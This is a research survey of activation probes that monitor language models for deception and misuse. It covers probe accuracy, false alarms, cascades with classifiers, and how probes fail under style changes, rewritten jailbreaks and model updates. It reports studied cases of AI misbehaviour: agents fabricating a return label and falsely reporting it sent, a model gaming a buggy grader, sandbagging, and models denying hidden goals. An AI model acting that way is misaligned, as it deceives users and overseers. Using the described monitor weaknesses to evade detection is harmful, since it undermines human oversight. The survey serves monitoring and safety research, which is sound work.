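Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in quite different situations, including one where a model conceals insider trading and another where it sandbags, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as these. Bajwa and Poesio report that it scored 0.964 on the role-playing scenarios, compared with 0.706 for their own smaller model. These were good results for a probe trained on simple facts, although it sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

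To find out which choices in this recipe matter most, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Rewriting the instructions may therefore improve a probe more than changing the layer.

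They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared three approaches on ten datasets.

| Probe on Gemma 2 9B | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest/deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

Matching the probe to the type of deception gained 0.108, more than three times the gain from the best universal probe. But the last row is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how all the probes had done on it. A developer facing an unknown kind of deception can't do that. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each type and used the probe designed for it, which beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases.

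Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of ten datasets and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations clearly contained the information needed to detect deception. The difficulty is finding the right direction without examples of the kind of deception the probe will have to detect.

### What the deception probes were reading

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive, but one of their own examples complicates this. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may have done so because lying would have been appropriate in that role.

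von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of explanation directly. In training data built from honest and dishonest instructions, other things vary along with honesty. A model trained to be honest disobeys that training when it lies, for example, so a probe may learn to recognise disobedience. The researchers wrote tasks that pulled the two apart. They asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, then gave the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

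Earlier truth and deception probes were rebuilt for Llama-3.3-70B, and all but one scored below 0.4 on this test, where 1 would mean ranking every correct answer as more truthful than every wrong one. The instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.170, meaning it usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the correct one. The exception scored 0.956, but its readings were reversed on other tests.

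The same study had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 at separating the characters' false claims from the ordinary assistant's correct answers. But the character descriptions alone were enough to tell the two apart. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same description, the score fell to 0.438.

Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because a user sees the same falsehood whether or not the model intends to deceive. A defender of the older probes could object that a model playing a flat-earther on request isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent shouldn't fire. This objection has some force against the role-playing result but hardly any against the result with brackets.

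The researchers got better results by adding training examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer coincided with truth. Their new probe scored 1.000 on the brackets and 0.976 on the characters under a shared description. But they had designed it around these tests, and they expect that other confusions remain. One earlier probe passed all their tests of this kind on a newer model, Gemma 4, and still scored 0.171 on the characters.

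### Training on a handful of bad examples

A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of good transcripts and only a few bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared ways of handling this imbalance when training probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With between one and ten bad examples, probes trained on many good examples did better on average than probes trained on equal numbers of good and bad ones.

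They also had a language model write extra bad examples based on the real ones. This helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding too many made the probes worse. Larger models needed fewer bad examples, which is encouraging for developers of leading systems. However, spam, the stand-in for misalignment, is easier to work with because people know what it looks like and can collect as much of it as they want.

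McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on invented conversations performed better when as few as 32 real examples were added from the setting where the probe would be used. The invented conversations remained useful even when 256 real ones were available.

### Prediction, cause and steering

A probe can predict misbehaviour well without detecting anything that causes it. For example, an agent that copies the delivery charges writes a long table of numbers. If the honest runs contain no such tables, a probe could score perfectly by detecting tables. It would then also flag an honest agent that writes one for a good reason.

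Steering offers a way to check. To steer along the probe's direction, the researcher changes an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + a\,w$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the push. In the toy case, setting $a$ = 1 adds $w$ = (2, 1, 0) to the average good activation (1, 0, 2) and gives (3, 1, 2), the average bad activation. If the push makes the agent copy charges more often, the direction has some influence on cheating, but if the agent only writes more tables, the probe was detecting a by-product.

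Steering a model in any direction disturbs it, so the experiment needs a comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on trivia questions. On questions where the models had been giving wrong and unstable answers, this raised the rate of refusals to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering in a random direction that had an equal effect on unrelated text raised it by 1 to 9 points.

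A failed push is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in an activation equals the length of the task, plus 1 if the agent is cheating, and a second number equals the length alone. If cheating and honest runs are equally long on average, the difference in means is (1, 0). This makes a weak probe, because length varies by much more than 1. A logistic probe can learn (1, −1), which subtracts the length and separates the groups perfectly. But pushing the model along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which doesn't depend on cheating.

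Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in real models. They constructed a range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{good}})$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers vary together within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. Here a small $\lambda$ corrects for that variation, as the logistic probe did with length, and a large one gives the plain difference in means. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe lay nearer the corrected end than the best steering direction did, in all three models. The best truthfulness probes shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference in means at the same side effect. For sentiment the two were about equally strong, so the size of the gap depends on the property.

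This may help explain why steering along a hallucination probe corrected no false answers in *Detection Without Correction*. The probe could have detected a relevant signal even if its direction was a poor one for steering.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a change. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards deception on the role-playing scenarios, this affected how the model judged deception much more than how deceptively it wrote. They asked the model whether the assistant in an honest transcript was being deceptive, and strong steering along the difference in means moved its answer 35% of the way to the one it gave for deceptive transcripts. When the steered model wrote its own replies, another language model rated their deceptiveness at most 1.3 points differently on a ten-point scale.

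Even a direction that does control behaviour is itself a result of the model's training.

### Other ways to read activations

A probe detects only the property its builder thought to label. Autoencoders are meant to avoid this limit. They learn to convert an activation into another form and then rebuild the original from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the intermediate form is a very long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and researchers try to work out what each feature represents. Tillman and Mossing compared probes built on such features with probes built on raw activations. They also found that adding a task-specific prompt before recording the activations made the raw-activation probes more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues used only raw activations because other research had questioned how reliable sparse autoencoders are for monitoring. In a natural language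 autoencoder, the intermediate form is ordinary text, such as the "compliance marker" phrase from Claude Mythos Preview.

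## From a probe score to an alarm that prevents harm

For a probe's score to prevent harm, the developer has to choose a threshold, decide what happens when a score crosses it, and have someone or something ready to respond. A monitor runs at a single threshold, so AUROC alone can't describe its performance. Two rates describe it at that threshold: recall, the share of harmful cases the probe flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a developer who wants to catch more harmful cases will also flag more harmless ones.

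### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a coding agent cheats in 100 of 1,000,000 sessions, and that a probe has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The probe flags 90 of the cheating sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that involve cheating, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. A reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged sessions for every cheat found.

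The probe looks accurate by both of its own measures, and the trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common cheating is to begin with. If $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, $f$ must be about as small as $p \times r$ for half the alarms to be real. In the example that is 0.009%, less than a hundredth of the probe's actual false-positive rate. As a rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless cases could still have a false-positive rate as high as $3/n$. To be confident of 0.009%, a developer would therefore need more than 30,000 harmless test sessions with no false alarms.

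Published tests rarely resemble these conditions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has hijacked it. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the detectors they built themselves had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. If they hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to probes, although these detectors read tool calls rather than activations.

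The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. For a probe that has learned to detect tables of numbers, honest sessions that contain tables are hard negatives, and a developer who leaves them out of the test will underestimate the false-positive rate.

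### A high AUROC with low recall

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far recall can fall at a strict threshold. The benchmark gives agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or splitting a bill, then puts them under pressure, for example with a broken file or an order from an apparent authority. One task was to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

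A language model judge compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. One of the judge's labels was falsification, which meant an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. They tested the probes on runs by Google's Gemini models.

| Target | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
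|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

A probe can have an AUROC of 0.979 and only 18.9% recall because AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A monitor for rare events has to operate at false-positive rates below 1%, and that range contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A probe that caught nothing below a 1% false-positive rate and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

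The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 37 falsified runs. Between the first two thresholds, the increase in recall comes from catching 21 runs instead of 7. The false-positive rates are also per turn, and an average run had 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. However, the probe was applied to one model's activations while that model processed another model's transcript, so a probe on the model doing the deceiving might perform better.

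### Screening with a probe and checking with something better

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. In a cascade, a probe that takes little compute screens everything, and a model that takes more compute reviews only what the probe flags. The developer can then keep a low threshold without acting on every alarm. McKenzie and colleagues described their work as the first to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in this way.

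Suppose the second check in the illustrative example has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the probe's. It flags 81 of the 90 real cases it receives and about 10 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 89%, although the expensive model reads only about 1% of the sessions.

Overall recall has fallen to 81%. The second check cannot recover the 10 cases the probe missed, so it makes sense to set the probe's threshold low. If a lower threshold gave the probe 98% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, the cascade would flag 88 real cases and 50 harmless ones, but it would require about five times as much reviewing.

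That cost depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. *StepShield* (2026) analysed a cascade in which simple pattern-matching rules passed uncertain steps to a language model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, so the saving stayed at 74 to 75%. A developer can therefore budget for a cascade without knowing how often the agents misbehave.

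Anthropic has tested a cascade of this kind on the traffic of a commercial model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. When the probe's average score over recent tokens crosses a threshold, the conversation goes to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both readings:

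$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the flag rate, which determines how many queries the system would refuse, was 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three earlier designs and also paid people to attack each one. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

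| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Queries refused | High-risk attacks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe cascade uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads the whole exchange, and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. The improvement in security is less certain. The last row is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, and the second row on two in 226,000. These are too few successes to rank the systems. The refusal rate doesn't measure precision either, because it counts both dangerous requests and harmless ones refused by mistake.

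Google DeepMind's Gemini probes can likewise pass uncertain cases to a language model.

A cascade works best when its two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But errors can be less correlated without being independent. If the second check in the example tended to make the same mistakes as the probe, it might wrongly confirm 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 0.1%. That would leave about 1,000 harmless cases beside the 81 real ones, and precision would fall to 7.5%.

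### What a probe adds to reading the output

The probe in a cascade mainly saves money. It may also catch things that a reader of the text would miss, depending on how much evidence of them appears in the text.

A small experiment from July 2026 used reinforcement learning to train a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic, with a bug planted in the grader. Besides the right answer, the grader accepted the total obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found the bug. The experimenter then made the sums harder and put the wrong total in the prompt as a hint, and within about five training steps the model was copying the hint every time.

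A probe on the model's activations detected when the model copied the hinted answer, with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the hint was right 100% of the time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe also gave no early warning, scoring 0.565, close to chance, on activations from just before the model began to answer. The experimenter then changed the grader to require visible working, hoping the model would disguise its cheating in a way that only a probe would catch. Instead, the model did the arithmetic honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

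The experiment used one small model, an artificial task and single training runs, and a more capable model might well learn to fake the working. The result is still a fair warning about the delivery-charge agent. If the agent copies the expected charges into its program, a script that searches for them will probably catch it as reliably as a probe, and the developer can check the script by reading it.

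Probes may also depend on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after removing such text, for example system prompts or written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 150,000 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant said something it had reason to believe was false, a far larger and more varied set than earlier deception probes used. They tested the probes on agents given a harmful side task to carry out in secret. After every tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "yes" and "no".

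In the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agent's actions. The probes' advantage was clearer at a 1% false-positive rate, where a probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main text monitor did. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning. The researchers also set every detector's threshold on the test data, which a developer can't do in advance, and they acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

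Their other tests used lies that no reader of the text could detect. They compared false denials from models trained to have and deny a hidden goal with identical denials from models without the goal. In one such comparison, the probe caught 94% of the false denials while flagging 3% of the honest ones. Across eight hidden goals, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. A simpler method, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", did about as well on these models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. So the model's internal numbers contain information missing from its text, although a trained probe isn't always necessary to extract it.

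### Acting on the alarm in time

An accurate alarm still fails if the response is wrong or late. Many plans end with a human reviewer, whose judgement may be much worse than that of the second check in the illustrative example. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors reviewed research assignments for sabotage. At a threshold of 50% confidence, they flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of the 49 harmless ones. Auditors with the same error rates reviewing the probe's 10,089 alarms in the example would correctly confirm about 49 real cases and wrongly confirm about 3,469 harmless ones. Sabotage in a long research project is probably harder to recognise than a table of copied charges, so reviewers might do much better on simpler cases.

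False alarms also overload staff, reduce trust in the system, and may lead people to ignore real alarms, according to *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). Lowering the threshold to improve recall may therefore cause people to respond to a smaller share of the alarms.

An alarm's timing matters when the harm can't be undone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested text monitors on runs in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. It defines a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's goal. In one run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to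 keep the data from the attacker.

With thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs, most monitors flagged 78 to 96% of the harmful ones. But the first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14 to 50% of harmful runs. Nearly all of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Pramod and colleagues give no credit for an early flag. That seems too strict if the only aim is to prevent harm, since stopping the agent at message 10 would also protect the passwords. However, a reviewer who looks at message 10 might find nothing wrong and let the run continue.

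### How much harm remains

These factors fit into one formula. Let $N$ be the number of sessions, $p$ the rate of misbehaviour, $r$ the recall of the whole monitoring system, and $a$ the chance that someone or something acts on a real alarm in time. The number of harmful cases that get through is

$$\text{remaining harm} = N \times p \times (1 - r \times a)$$

Monitoring raises $r \times a$, while a successful training intervention lowers $p$. The table applies the formula to the coding agent, using the cascade's recall of 0.81 and assuming $a$ is 0.9. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

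| | Harmful attempts ($N \times p$) | $r \times a$ | Harmful cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring only | 100 | 0.729 | about 27 |
| Training that cuts $p$ by 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both, if the effects are independent | 10 | 0.729 | 2.7 |
| Both, if the surviving cases are harder to detect | 10 | 0.3 | 7 |

Training beats monitoring here only because it is assumed to cut misbehaviour by 90%. If it cut misbehaviour by half, 50 cases would remain and monitoring would be the better choice. But monitoring is limited too, because $r \times a$ can't exceed the smaller of its two factors. If people act on 90% of real alarms in time, the monitor would need perfect recall to match a 90% cut in misbehaviour.

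The fourth row assumes that training leaves the monitor as effective as before, which may be optimistic for two reasons. First, successful training makes real cases rarer, so each alarm is less likely to be real. With 10 cheating sessions in a million instead of 100, the cascade flags about 8 real cases and still flags 10 harmless ones, so precision drops from 89% to 45% with the same two detectors. Reviewers who find that most alarms are false may start to dismiss the real ones, which would lower $a$.

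The other is that training may remove the obvious cheats first. An agent that no longer copies a whole table of charges might still write a sensible-looking program with special rules for the three parcel sizes that kept failing. A probe built on examples of the tables could easily miss such a program, which would lower $r$. In the last row, $r \times a$ has fallen from 0.729 to 0.3, so the monitor stops only 3 of the 10 attempts left after training, and 7 cases remain instead of 2.7.

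## How probes hold up in new conditions and under adversarial pressure

A probe that did well in its developer's tests can fail later for three reasons. The most ordinary is distribution shift, where the new data differ from the examples the developer used to build the probe. For instance, the delivery-charge agent might start working for a client whose staff write in slang. The second is evasion, where a user who wants forbidden help deliberately rewords the request until the probe misses it. The third is further training, which changes the model's activations even if every prompt stays the same.

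A probe can withstand one kind of change or attack and fail under another, and the remedies differ. Training on more varied examples may fix a probe that fails on slang, but a user trying to evade the probe will look for inputs the new examples don't cover.

### New styles and new kinds of deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes still work when only the style of a model's answers changes. The study used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Kumar instructed each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained logistic probes to tell the two apart. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean, robotic or sarcastic, and ran the same probes on those answers.

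| Gemma 3 model | AUROC on ordinary answers | Mean AUROC over eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Instructing the largest model to use a different tone reduced its probe's performance from perfect to chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned. The smallest model often ignored the instruction, so the test was easier for its probe.

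Kumar next trained probes on the 4B and 27B models with four of the styles added to the training data, and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data and had little to do with model size.

The extra data probably explains only part of the recovery. The original 27B probe read layer 27 and averaged 0.485 on the four styles that Kumar later held out. The second experiment read layer 34, where a probe trained without any extra styles already averaged 0.921. Adding the styles raised this to 0.983, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Developers may still need varied data to find the better layer, because probes at both layers score 1.000 on ordinary answers.

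Two more of Kumar's results limit what the recovery means. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The 27B probe scored 0.998 on these failed lies and 1.000 on the successful ones, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. The 27B probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 when tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining such probes at the layer that suited the new task didn't help on average. Adding text in the voices of pirates and poets to the training data makes the probe less sensitive to style, but a developer can't assume that it will recognise a new kind of lie.

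### A lost signal or a narrow fit

A probe may fail on new data because the model no longer represents the relevant difference in a form that a probe can read, in which case better fitting would not help. Or the model may still represent the difference, but the probe reads the wrong direction. A score like 0.147 suggests the second explanation, since a probe with nothing to read would score about 0.5.

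In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game to separate the two explanations. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test trial.

A developer who has never caught the model lying might fit a truth probe on the ally trials alone. In those trials the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same number, so nothing in the data determines which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In the rival trials the two numbers are always opposite. Swapping the labels while keeping the probe's scores reverses every comparison in the AUROC, so

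$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The ally-only probe scored 0.006 on the truth in rival trials, which by the equation means it scored 0.994 at detecting the required answer. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe on both ally and rival trials, it scored 1.000 on the truth using the same activations from the same layer. The truth was therefore readable from those activations, although the 0.006 alone suggests a model that has learned to hide what it knows.

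The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including the rival. It also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have before catching the model lying. Since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have read a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in this version.

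Adding examples in which the two possible meanings call for different labels fixed the problem. The same fix worked for the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that failed to distinguish obedience from truth.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested probes on more realistic deception. A probe trained on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. To see whether the role-playing activations lacked the information needed for these tasks, they took the 100 directions along which those activations vary most (the principal components). Probes trained on the new tasks using only these directions scored at least 0.869, so the information was present, but the original probe had combined it in a way that didn't transfer.

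They then trained the probe, still on role-playing, with only some of the components. When they chose the components using labelled examples from the new task, about 15 were enough to reach 0.929 on insider trading, and 14 to reach 0.832 on sandbagging. Using only the components that the original probe had weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full set. Many of these heavily weighted components seem to encode surface features of the role-playing texts.

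A developer facing an unknown kind of deception has no labelled examples of it, so the researchers tried choosing components without them. A language model read the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

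| Probe trained on role-playing | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The experiment covers one small model and one source of training data, and the gain on sandbagging is slight. Still, its result agrees with those of Kumar and Jayabahu. In all three studies, the signal was still present in the activations under new conditions, but the probes had been fitted too narrowly. This is more encouraging for researchers than for developers already using a probe, because the largest recoveries in performance depended on knowing something about the new conditions in advance.

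The alternative is to collect examples so varied that few conditions are new. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with their 150,000 transcripts. Their probes worked well on models with a hidden goal, where earlier researchers had found probes ineffective. Their probes were also more complex, so the variety of examples may not explain all of the improvement.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests

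*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the best public account of probes meeting these problems in a commercial product. Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to identify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The developers trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short.

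Mean and attention pooling failed on very long prompts because they diluted the harmful request. Training on long prompts solved this, and an attention probe trained that way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But using long prompts raised the cost of training 22-fold, because the activations no longer fitted in the memory of the developers' chips.

They looked instead for designs that would learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A small neural network first transforms each activation into a shorter list $y_j$. In the design they call MultiMax, the probe then has several sets of weights $v_h$, called heads. Each head finds its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up the results:

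$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, so the selected design first averages over ten-token windows. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at something close to MultiMax. The performance of its final design was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe.

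To set the thresholds, the developers weighted the error rates by importance: 50 for false alarms on everyday prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. The table compares two probes with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompts.

| | Mean-pooled linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
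| Everyday short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn cybersecurity conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| With known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
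| **Weighted error** | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe performs nearly as well as the language model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. It does better on long attacks but worse on conversations that become malicious over several turns, perhaps partly because the training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

The last two kinds of attack come from users who try to avoid detection. The selected probe missed 2.4% of jailbreaks that were already public, but 42.5% of requests that another language model had rewritten to get through. An automated judge checked that the rewritten requests still drew harmful answers, so the probe wasn't just passing requests that had become harmless. The language-model classifier also missed a fifth of the rewritten requests. A developer who had tested only the public jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated how well the probe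 would detect a new attack.

These rates also depend on the threshold. The developers had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1, which favours a stricter threshold. With that weight, a probe of the selected design flagged only 0.2% of everyday prompts but missed 7.7% of the known jailbreaks and 69.6% of the rewritten attacks.

A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, while sending only about 8% of the prompts to the language model. A cascade could also have a lower error than the language model alone at around a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

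Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. The probes also monitor only user inputs, so their error rates apply only to misuse by users.

### When the model changes under the probe

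Developers update their models often, and a probe fitted to the old version may not work well on the new one. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models. The updates included common forms of fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model costs less to run.

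Quantisation lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused drops this large in 43 to 54% of cases, although nobody had trained the models to avoid the probes. Across all updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases with probes for personal information, compared with 8% with refusal probes.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but had moved. Duan also repaired frozen probes without new labels, by learning a transformation from the new model's activations back to the old one's. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70, and all 111 cases that needed repair met this standard.

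A monitor can also fail without any change in its AUROC. Suppose an honest transcript scores 2, a cheating one scores 7, and the threshold is 4.5. If an update adds 3 to every score, the transcripts score 5 and 10. Their order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is the same, but the monitor now flags the honest transcript.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that ordinary public model updates can sharply change a probe's false-positive rate. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. In the earlier example of a million coding sessions, that update would raise the number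 of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 150,000, and a developer who checked only the AUROC would miss the increase.

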